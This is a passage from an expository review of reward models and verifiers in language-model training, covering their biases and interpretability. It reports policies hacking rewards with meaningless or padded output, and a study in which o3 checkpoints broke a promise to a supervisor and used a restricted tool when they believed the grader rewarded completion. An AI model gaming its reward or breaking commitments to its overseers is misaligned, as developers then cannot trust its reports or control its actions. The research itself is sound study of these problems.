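On one set of mathematics problems, a rule accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, so $J$ was 0.90. A language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so its $J$ was 0.50. If such errors are random, they mostly slow learning. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of questions, and the policy still reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But another language model collapsed when they reversed the reward on 30%.

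Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are much more dangerous, even if they are rare at first. In a controlled arithmetic task, researchers planted one such error in the checker, and the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. Verifiers without planted errors have similar weaknesses. Some language models approve empty or meaningless answers, and in one study five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

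*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tracked this during training by using GPT-4o as a separate judge of correctness. When the researchers used a verifier they had trained for the task, its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's judgements as the policy learned to produce meaningless text that the verifier accepted. Training with the rule-based verifier, or with a language model not specially trained as a verifier, did not show the same instability. In a separate test, though, simple meaningless patterns also fooled general-purpose models. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, verifiers that write out a judgement were easy to fool this way, while those that output only a score held up well.

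### What fixed checks leave unsolved

A fixed check avoids the problem of opacity, at least for the reward itself, because a developer can read the rule, find out why it rejected "0.5" and correct it. But a readable check can still be incomplete. When researchers expanded the tests in a popular programming benchmark 80-fold, measured success rates fell by up to 29%. Even a computer-checked proof establishes only the formal statement, which may not match the intended problem.

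Fixed checks also reward only what they check. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, since neither flaw affected the answer. DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly reduced performance. A check on outcomes also provides less training signal once the policy usually succeeds. If all 16 responses to a question earn 1, each reward equals the group's average, so GRPO does not reinforce any response over the others, however much their reasoning differs.

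Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, observed this in an artificial task whose rules were simple enough to compute every valid justification. A policy had to decide whether to authorise a request and cite its reasons. It soon stopped learning from rewards based only on the decision. A reward for citing *sufficient* reasons let the policy pad its list with irrelevant ones. That reward finished at 0.94 out of 1, while the true faithfulness of the reasons fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The fall is modest and comes from 96 test cases, but because the valid justifications were computed exactly, there is little doubt about what the reward missed.

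Rules can sometimes check steps as well. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives a check for each operation in a program from the input and output types that the operation declares. The paper objects that learned step scores bring back the opacity and the openness to gaming that fixed checks had removed. But its method needs steps with a formal structure, which ordinary prose lacks.

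For open-ended requests, DeepSeek went back to learned rewards. It trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by another of its language models, choosing pairs so that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall. It used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the policy could learn to exploit them with longer training. DeepSeek names writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build.

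A policy trained with any grader, learned or fixed, may also come to act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against the wishes of its users or developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training.

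The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks at all costs and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. If behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader, the copies should break the promise at different rates.

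| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 coding tests, the copies also increasingly followed the grader's supposed style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, while conflicts between other authorities changed their behaviour comparatively little. Their stated reasoning was a poor indicator of the change. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two versions mentioned the grader in 30% and 32% of transcripts, although their sensitivity to it differed greatly.

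The experiment supports a claim about these versions of o3 on coding and honesty tests, not about all reinforcement learning. The invented documents may also have affected more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a user, a grader or company leaders. In short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom the model was trained to please every time. They point out that a policy that tries to please one of these parties can earn the same reward as one that does what its developers want, so a more accurate grader would not necessarily distinguish between the two policies.

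## Tests of released reward models with altered answers

A developer can learn what a reward model favours without training a policy against it, by altering only one feature of an answer and checking whether the score changes. Anyone can do this with a released reward model, because the test requires only the model's scores.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example of what happens without that control. It compares two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short, plain and correct. The other has bold text, several paragraphs and a cheerful opening, and it attributes the change to an invented "autumn hormone". FsfairX, a public reward model, scored the false answer slightly higher, at −3.031 against −3.047 for the correct one. Something outweighed correctness, but the answers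 differ in length, layout and tone, so the scores don't show which of these mattered.

### Why researchers rewrite an answer twice

Averaging over thousands of answers doesn't solve the problem. If the negative film reviews in a dataset contain more typos than the positive ones, a reward model that penalises only typos will seem to reward positive sentiment. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, therefore define a reward model's response to a feature as the average difference

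$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_0)\big],$$

where $y_1$ and $y_0$ are two versions of one answer, identical except that $y_1$ has the feature. Real datasets don't contain such pairs, so the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rewrite answers with instructions to change the feature and nothing else.

GPT-4o still makes other changes, and it tends to correct typos whatever the instruction. To see how much this matters, the researchers picked a feature that shouldn't affect a score, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and put typos into 30% of the words in the reviews that start with one. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6, so starting with a vowel appeared to lower the score by 2 points. But when GPT-4o rewrote its own version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, which means the 2-point difference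 came from the corrected typos.

The remedy is to leave the original out and compare the two rewrites. Let $\text{Re}(y,1)$ be a rewrite of $y$ that has the feature and $\text{Re}(y,0)$ one that lacks it. For an answer that lacks the feature to begin with, the estimate is

$$R\big(x,\text{Re}(y,1)\big)-R\big(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big).$$

If an answer already has the attribute being tested, GPT-4o does the rewrites in the opposite order. Because GPT-4o has rewritten both texts, its habitual changes affect both scores and cancel out on average.

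This assumes that GPT-4o's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes the feature, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's own effect. The first assumption is hard to meet for length, because GPT-4o has to add something to make an answer longer, which may be a useful detail or a new mistake, while shortening only removes material.

The effect of length on several leading reward models was much smaller when measured with two rewrites than a simple comparison suggested. Reber and colleagues think length bias may be mainly an artefact of uncontrolled comparisons. They also tested a reward model whose developers had tried to remove the biases of FsfairX. It had improved less on length than it first seemed, and it may have started to penalise complexity. A small effect per answer can still matter in training, since a policy can lengthen every answer it gives.

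### Where reward models and people disagree

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the double rewrite to compare reward models with people. They studied length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness (mentioning many points without saying anything specific about them). For each feature, they made 100 pairs of answers in which one answer had more of the feature, and collected three human judgements per pair. They also scored the pairs with four public reward models, all trained on the same preference data.

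The reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, but the results varied widely by feature. Reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, people did so about as often, and the two conflicted in only 12.6% of pairs.

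Reward models also chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, or slightly less often, but the models and people disagreed on 40.6% of pairs. If each had picked the sycophantic answer at random half the time, they would have disagreed on 50%.

Some of that conflict is noise in the human judgements. The researchers report how well the three judges agreed, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Judges who chose between two answers by coin toss would average 75%. The actual judges averaged 74.1% on sycophancy and 71.9% on length, although they could also call a tie, which may have lowered the figures. The majority vote of three judges is therefore an unreliable standard for these two features, and even an excellent reward model would often have conflicted with it.

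Agreement was highest on vagueness, at 85.7%, but the researchers did the judging there themselves because the questions needed expertise. The vagueness pairs may also mix two features. In the study's printed example, the vague version is a series of points with headings. These reward models strongly favour structure, which could explain some of their apparent preference for vagueness.

The reward models' error on jargon may have come from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. People chose it far less often in the controlled pairs, where the answers differed in little else. The reward models' rate of 47.5% is much closer to the rate in the training data than to people's rate in the controlled pairs. Perhaps jargon in ordinary data tends to come with expertise, and annotators chose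 those answers for the expertise.

LLM judges had similar problems. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to train the biases away. They looked for training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged and still labeled as better. Further training on 500 to 1,000 of these *counterfactual pairs* per feature cut the average rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

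| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it (points) | Change in conflict with people (points) | 95% interval for the change in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. Conflict on structure and sycophancy rose slightly, probably because the reward models had not been overrating those features. In the new pairs, the feature appears only in the losing answer, so training on them pushes a reward model to mark it down everywhere. That is more appropriate for pointless jargon than for lists, which people often want.

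The method also requires someone to name the bias first. *RewardExplainer* automates that step. It produced six candidate biases, more specific than "length" or "confidence", from 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model. Counterfactual pairs built from such candidates made three reward models more robust on two tests of bias and left their general accuracy largely intact.

### Why newer reward models can penalise long answers

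In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found a length bias in the opposite direction. They tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. For each school arithmetic problem, they prepared a concise correct solution, a wrong one of similar length, and a verbose correct one. The verbose solutions averaged 477 words and the concise ones 171. If length doesn't matter, a reward model should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is concise or verbose.

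| Reward model | Chose the concise correct solution over the wrong one | Chose the verbose correct solution over the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long, and its high score on verbose solutions comes from favouring length. All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. But the researchers' test used a single rewrite by a fairly small language model, so mistakes or clumsy phrasing added with the padding could explain part of the drop.

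The findings of Bharadwaj and colleagues are compatible with this. They tested an earlier generation of reward models, mostly on general questions, where a longer answer may seem more helpful. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that ordinary reward models scored longer solutions to mathematics problems markedly lower.

A single reward model can appear to have both biases. On RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores had a correlation of 0.27 with answer length. That figure pools answers to different prompts, and the longer ones may simply have been better.

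Benchmarks can also encourage overshooting. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding features that reveal a dataset's labels, showed that in one of RewardBench 2's six subsets, length and formatting were among the strongest signs of a *rejected* answer. A reward model could raise its score on that subset by rating long, heavily formatted answers lower.

### Hedging, order and style

People often want an answer to admit uncertainty. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model able to do a task should rank answers in this order:

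$$r(\text{correct})\ge r(\text{correct, hedged})\ge r(\text{wrong, hedged})\ge r(\text{wrong}).$$

Researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to four sets of questions. When only the correct answer was hedged, the five reward models picked it less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. They also generally scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge. On arithmetic, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer in 0.7% of cases. In training, such scores would reward a policy for sounding certain even when it is not.

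The order of the options also affected accuracy. On arithmetic questions that listed the options in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B was 24 points more accurate when the correct option came first than when it came last. On two of the other three sets the difference was 3 points or less, and on the third it was zero. The newer models mostly favoured the first option and the DeBERTa model the last.

For style, Fein and colleagues asked whether a reward model favours text that sounds like a particular language model. They took 4,800 answers written by 24 language models and used ten others to calculate how predictable each answer was. Let $s_m(y\mid x)$ be the log-probability that model $m$ gives the answer, divided by the answer's size in bytes. The measure of style is

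$$\Delta s_m(x,y)=s_m(y\mid x)-\operatorname{median}_{p\neq m}\,s_p(y\mid x),$$

which is high when the answer is more typical of model $m$ than of the rest. Every reward model's scores were correlated with this measure, on average at about 0.1 in size, and at 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. This is weaker evidence than an altered answer provides. Nobody held quality fixed, so if answers typical of a certain model also tend to be better, a good reward model would show the same correlation.

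### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues tried to fix these biases without retraining. They ran examples with and without a feature through the reward model and recorded the internal values, or *activations*, from which it calculates the score. The difference between the two average activations, scaled to length one, is a direction $p$ that roughly stands for the feature. From each new activation $h$ they then subtracted the part that lies along this direction:

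$$h_{\text{new}}=h-\alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\alpha=1$ removes that part completely. To remove several directions, they first made them perpendicular to one another and then subtracted each.

If the final layer computes the reward as a weighted sum $w^{\top}h$, the repair changes the reward to

$$r_{\text{new}}=r-\alpha\,(p^{\top}h)(w^{\top}p).$$

Suppose $w^{\top}p$ is −0.5 for verbosity, and $p^{\top}h$ is 6 for a padded answer and 2 for a concise one. Verbosity then lowers the padded answer's score by 3 points and the concise one's by 1 point. Setting $\alpha=1$ removes both penalties, so the padded answer gains 2 points relative to the concise one.

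This repair worked well on length and hedging. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy with verbose correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and the average loss from hedging a correct answer fell from 22.6 points to about zero. Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, even with several directions removed. In their formal test, the researchers allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the gap between the top five models on that benchmark. Order effects shrank for some reward models and hardly changed for others.

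Removing too much can destroy useful information. In another test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how well the level a reward model favoured correlated with its accuracy. Completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, because that model's preference for confidence had carried information about whether the answer was right.

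The method worked poorly on sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models stopped ranking the correct answer first in 24 to 63% of the cases where they otherwise would have, which fits the reward tilts that Shapira and colleagues measured. On one set of questions, removing the agreement direction cut this rate for Skywork-Qwen-8B from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced how often a correct suggestion helped on questions the model had been getting wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The reward model seems to use much the same internal signal to follow wrong suggestions as to follow correct ones. Fein and colleagues expect the method to work poorly on style too, since style's effects depend on the prompt and are bound up with content.

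Shinoda and colleagues intervened on individual neurons, the units whose outputs make up the activations. They took the neurons most closely correlated with length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the question, exclamation marks or bold text, less than 2% of the total, and fixed them at their median values. On pairs where the better answer was shorter, this raised FsfairX's accuracy only from 77.9% to 78.0%, while a simple length penalty raised it to 85.1%. Where the better answer was longer, the penalty lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5%, while the neuron method did not lower it. However, the neuron method made the paragraph bias slightly worse.

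### Repairs that move the problem

Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. Average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Growing overconfidence may not explain the whole loss of accuracy, because shorter answers may also leave out useful working.

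The theory of the ideal trained policy shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features $\phi_j$ with weights $g_j$, and the features of the base policy's answers are normally distributed. Training then moves the average of feature $i$ by

$$\beta\sum_j g_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i,\phi_j).$$

Suppose length and confidence each have a weight of 1 in the reward and a variance of 1. Their covariance is −0.5, because hedging makes an answer longer and less confident. Confidence then rises by $\beta(1-0.5)=0.5\beta$. Without the reward for length, it rises by $\beta$, twice as much, even though its weight in the reward is the same.

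No test on a fixed set of answers can rule this out. Lamparth and colleagues prove that repaired reward models with identical results on such a set can succeed without side effects, introduce a new bias or lower quality, depending only on the base policy. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to optimise a policy against the reward before and after the repair, and measure quality and the other suspect features each time. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with all of this evidence. One of the 30 was the removal of directions, which several of the same researchers had proposed. When they retested it with best-of-N, it improved results for four of five reward models.

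In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling policy against a reward model built from psychologists' preferences. Meanwhile, a language model searched the policy's replies for suspicious habits that earned high scores, and found 20. After the researchers retrained the reward model on these habits, the policy still learned to exploit it. Penalising each habit as it appeared worked better. With the original reward model, the penalties raised the policy's final score on an outside test of counselling from 3.37 to 3.80.

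### When a liking is a bias

All these repairs assume that someone has decided which preferences are wrong. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) makes that decision explicit by separating *target features*, which developers want a reward model to learn, from *spoiler features*, which it learns by accident. The researchers studied Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 pairs, for which the target features are helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 labelled every text for these and for 17 possible spoilers, such as eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then estimated how many points each feature added to the reward when the prompt and the other labelled features stayed the same.

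The researchers compared two small reward models, one trained without Anthropic's data and one trained with it. The reward for harmlessness was −0.85 in the first and 2.09 in the second, while the reward for eloquence was 1.40 in the first and 0.81 in the second. Training on the data therefore led the model to reward harmlessness, the main intended value, and reduced the unintended reward for eloquence without removing it. When the researchers reworded a sample of the answers in a follow-up, agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%, and tone was the only feature with a clear effect.

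The second reward model still disagreed with the human choice in 26% of pairs, but not all of this disagreement is bias. On the pairs where both reward models disagreed with the human choice, GPT-4's labels agreed with it only 34% of the time. Revel and colleagues looked at examples and often couldn't tell the two answers apart. The human labels may be mistaken in many of these cases, or language models may make the same mistakes as each other.

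Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as *spurious* if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are fixed. Whether a feature counts as spurious therefore depends on which other features are listed. For example, longer answers tend to contain more useful detail, so length will count as relevant if "useful detail" is left off the list, but may turn out to be spurious if it is included. The definition also assumes a true reward, and there are no reference answers to determine one for questions of value, on which reward models built from different base models differ.

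Bharadwaj and colleagues instead use people's choices as the standard, so an ideal reward model would choose lists about as often as people do. By that standard, a liking for structure is a real preference. But a reward model that chose flattery as often as people do would also meet the standard, even when the flattering answer was false. For factual questions, the correct answer is a better standard, and Fein and colleagues used it.

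Neither standard accounts for repetition. Starting a reply with "Okay" is harmless, and a psychologist might reasonably prefer it in a given conversation. When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy against their counselling reward, the share of replies that started this way grew from almost none to about 60%. When they trained a story-writing policy against a different reward model, nearly every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt. A test that alters one answer at a time can't detect this kind of fault, because the fault is how often the policy does the same thing.

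## Attempts to read finished reward models

Researchers who test a reward model by altering answers have to choose beforehand which features to alter, so they can miss a preference nobody suspected. Others have tried to find out what a finished reward model favours without choosing features first. They have scored every possible one-word answer, examined the network's internal values, and translated scores into written criteria or training examples.

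An explanation found in any of these ways can predict a reward model's choices without identifying what causes them, so researchers have to change the supposed cause and see whether the score changes.

### Every possible one-word answer

Most questions have too many possible answers to score them all, but a question that asks for one word is an exception. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten public reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for reward models built from Meta's Llama 3 language models and 256,000 for those built from Google's Gemma 2, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

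One developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, building one from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "felicity" and "wonder". It also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. Its lowest scores went to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code.

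The researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher, as an outside standard. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million comparisons among more than 7,000 people, objects and ideas. The reward models' rankings of these items had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the users' ranking and 0.55 with each other. This means a reward model and the users would put a pair of items in the same order roughly 65% of the time, and two reward models would do so roughly 78% of the time, compared with 50% for random orderings. Five reward models ranked "unconditional love" first, one ranked "sports bra" first, and another ranked *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics, first.

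Christian and colleagues conclude that similarly trained reward models are not interchangeable. But the prompt is an extreme test, because it has no right answer and resembles little in the training data. Two reward models could disagree about the greatest thing ever and still agree about which of two answers to a tax question is better. The website's users are also not a representative sample of humanity, and they saw pictures that the reward models did not.

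Fragments of code scored low whether the prompt asked for the greatest or the worst thing ever, and evasive answers such as "depends" and "impossible" scored high on both, so changing the word did not simply reverse the ranking. On the "greatest" prompt, nine of the ten reward models separated pleasant words from one another more sharply than unpleasant words, while on the "worst" prompt five of them did the opposite. Some of this is what a good reward model should do, since the worst thing ever ought to be something unpleasant. But the researchers worry that reward models may distinguish poorly among bad responses because annotators normally say which response is better, never which is worse.

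The reward models gave very low scores to the names of some identity groups. EloEverything's users ranked "Black people" about 200th, but the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. "Homosexuals" was among the lowest-scoring tokens for the Llama-based model described above. When the researchers searched for the lowest-scoring two-token answers in the Gemma-based model, they found "Jews", next to a scrap of code, for both "greatest" and "worst".

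The low scores on both prompts fit the researchers' explanation better than learned hostility, which should give a group's name a high score as an answer to "worst". The researchers suspect that these names appear mainly in the rejected responses of datasets meant to make chatbots harmless, so the reward model learned to give low scores to any response that mentions them. They could not confirm this because developers document their training data poorly. If they are right, a policy trained on such a reward model might avoid mentioning these groups even when a good answer would mention them.

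Exhaustive search tests every one-token answer, so its results need no further check, but it doesn't cover longer answers. When the researchers allowed three tokens, the highest score they found for the "greatest" prompt in the Gemma-based model rose from 4.6 to 9.4. The highest-scoring answer was "LIFE" with two asterisks before it, as in the code for bold text, and a full stop after it. Punctuation and formatting can evidently affect the score as much as the choice between two good words.

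### Values inherited from the base model

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers controlled for how pleasant the words were. Annotators had no obvious reason to prefer common words, but a language model assigns them higher probabilities, so the preference may have come from the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues investigated this possibility in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), using the same ten reward models and 54 versions of the question.

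Researchers used lists of *agency* and *communion* words from psychology. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion words concern relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". When the researchers asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When they asked for something bad, both differences reversed. Familiarity with certain words would not by itself produce that reversal.

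Both the Gemma-based and the Llama-based models had more communion (relationship) words than agency (achievement) words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger in the Gemma-based models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

The same split appeared in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assigned to these words before anyone turned them into reward models. To look for differences beyond the two word lists, the researchers treated Llama as if someone had produced it by training Gemma on a reward. By the formula behind DPO, the implied reward for a token is proportional to the logarithm of Llama's probability $q$ divided by Gemma's probability $p$. Very rare tokens can dominate such a comparison, so the researchers weighted it by how often the two models would actually use the token:

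$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p).$$

If a token's probability is one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9, but the weighted value is only about 0.000003. A token with probabilities of 10% and 40% has a smaller logarithm, 1.4, but a much larger weighted value, 0.35. Of the roughly 85,500 tokens that the small versions of Llama and Gemma share, "Freedom" had the highest value and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also had a higher value than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families.

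The developers of the finished reward models also used different data and methods, so this evidence doesn't prove that the base model causes the difference between them. The researchers therefore trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 steps. It levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed.

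With a second dataset, they varied the amount of training data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. More data reduced the gap, but it became small only at about 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built from Qwen, a family of language models from Alibaba, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma-based ones, and still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also still had a wide gap. Their developers had used a method that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its leanings as well.

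These training runs are strong evidence that the base model matters, because nothing else differed between them. They are also a concrete example of what the theory of comparisons predicts. Few annotators have to choose between freedom and love, so their choices barely constrain how the reward model ranks the two, and it keeps the ranking it started with. The researchers expect policies trained on these rewards to show the same leanings, but did not train any.

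### The direction that produces the score

Word rankings say nothing about how a network arrives at its score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes a software library for tracing this, and it starts from the weighted sum in the reward model's final layer,

$$r=w^{\top}h+b,$$

where $h$ holds the internal values at the end of the response, $w$ the weights and $b$ a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible internal values. Moving $h$ along that direction raises the score, and moving it at right angles changes nothing. Suppose there were only two values and $w=(2,-1)$, with $b=0$. A response with values $(3,1)$ and another with values $(4,3)$ would both score 5, although the network represents them differently.

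The values in $h$ are themselves a sum. Each layer of the network adds two contributions to a running total. One comes from its attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and the other from its MLP part, which processes each position separately. If $h_0$ is the starting total and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the contributions of layer $\ell$, then

$$r=w^{\top}h_0+\sum_{\ell}\big(w^{\top}a_\ell+w^{\top}m_\ell\big)+b.$$

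For a reward model with 32 layers, this divides the score exactly into 64 contributions, the starting total and the constant. (Nadaf treats a rescaling step before the final layer as part of $w$.)

He applied the method to two public reward models with 8 billion parameters each, using about 695 pairs of responses. In one, from the Chinese company Skywork, the gap between the better and the worse response reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. The last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors in nearly every pair. This might suggest that the last few layers produce the judgement.

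Nadaf checked that conclusion with *activation patching*. He ran the reward model on the better response, replaced one part's output with what the same part had produced for the worse response, and measured how far the score moved. In a pair that tested helpfulness, the last layer's MLP contributed 5.6 points, more than any other part, yet replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the output of the first layer's MLP moved the score by 30.3 points. Across all 64 parts, larger contributions did not predict larger effects. The rank correlation between the two averaged −0.26 in the Skywork model and −0.03 in the other model, ArmoRM.

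His explanation is redundancy, meaning that parallel routes through the network compensate when one late part fails. This can't fully explain the result for the last layer, since no later layer remains to compensate. Perhaps the last layer adds nearly the same amount to both responses, so swapping its output would change little. The large effect of the first layer is also ambiguous. Every later layer depends on the first layer's output, so replacing that output may garble the text without showing that any judgement happens there.

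The patching results come from only three pairs per reward model, so the exact correlations mean little. Still, the results are reason enough not to report a contribution as a cause. Treating contributions as causes is tempting because calculating them takes about 10 seconds per pair, while patching all 64 parts takes about half an hour.

Nadaf also estimated a direction for each of six concepts by comparing the internal values for texts with and without that concept. In the Skywork model, all six directions pointed partly the same way as $w$. Two of the concepts were confidence and hedging, whose directions overlapped with $w$ by 0.26 and 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match. A reward model can hardly reward a quality and its opposite to the same degree, so the two directions probably share something that neither label describes. Adding a direction to the internal values raised the score almost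 exactly in proportion to its overlap with $w$. The formula for the final layer makes that likely whatever the direction stands for, so the result doesn't confirm the labels. Fein and colleagues ran a more informative test by removing bias directions and measuring how reward models' rankings of real answers changed.

### Splitting activations into features

A single internal value usually takes part in many unrelated computations, which makes it hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations in terms of a much larger set of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. One common version calculates

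$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(h-c)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_d\,z+c,$$

where $W_e$, $W_d$ and $c$ are learned. TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close as possible to the original $h$. Because only $K$ features can be active, each tends to specialise, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it most.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then trained a sparse autoencoder. It had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. They ranked the features by how much their activity differed between chosen and rejected responses. GPT-4o then rated the top-ranked features for relevance to safety, based on the texts that activated them. On a random sample of 500 features, its ratings exactly matched human ratings more than 80% of the time. The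 researchers kept 32 features.

Up to that point the evidence is only correlational. Shi and colleagues then used the features to score the training comparisons, changed the data, and trained new reward models. Removing the comparisons with the lowest safety scores improved the new models' results on safety tests. Tampering with a small number of the highest-scoring ones made those results much worse and left general chat ability almost intact. The features can therefore identify the training data that matter for safety. These experiments don't show whether the original reward model calculates its scores from those 32 features. Testing that would require switching them off in that model.

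*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports a test of that kind. The researchers took pairs of responses that a reward model ranked correctly and had GPT-4o reword the passages that most influenced the score, without changing their meaning, until the ranking flipped. In one example, a user says that drinking makes them feel better. The better response suggests breathing exercises instead of alcohol, and the worse one says it is glad that the user enjoys drinking. After GPT-4o lightly reworded both, the reward model ranked the worse one higher.

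The researchers then trained a small classifier to tell the flipped pairs from the originals. For an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and Anthropic's dataset, the classifier was 50.9% accurate using raw activations, about the same as guessing, and 94.6% accurate using features from a sparse autoencoder.

If the features that mark flipped pairs also cause the flips, suppressing those features should restore the correct ranking. The researchers tried this and also tried adding a learned correction, based on all the features, to the score.

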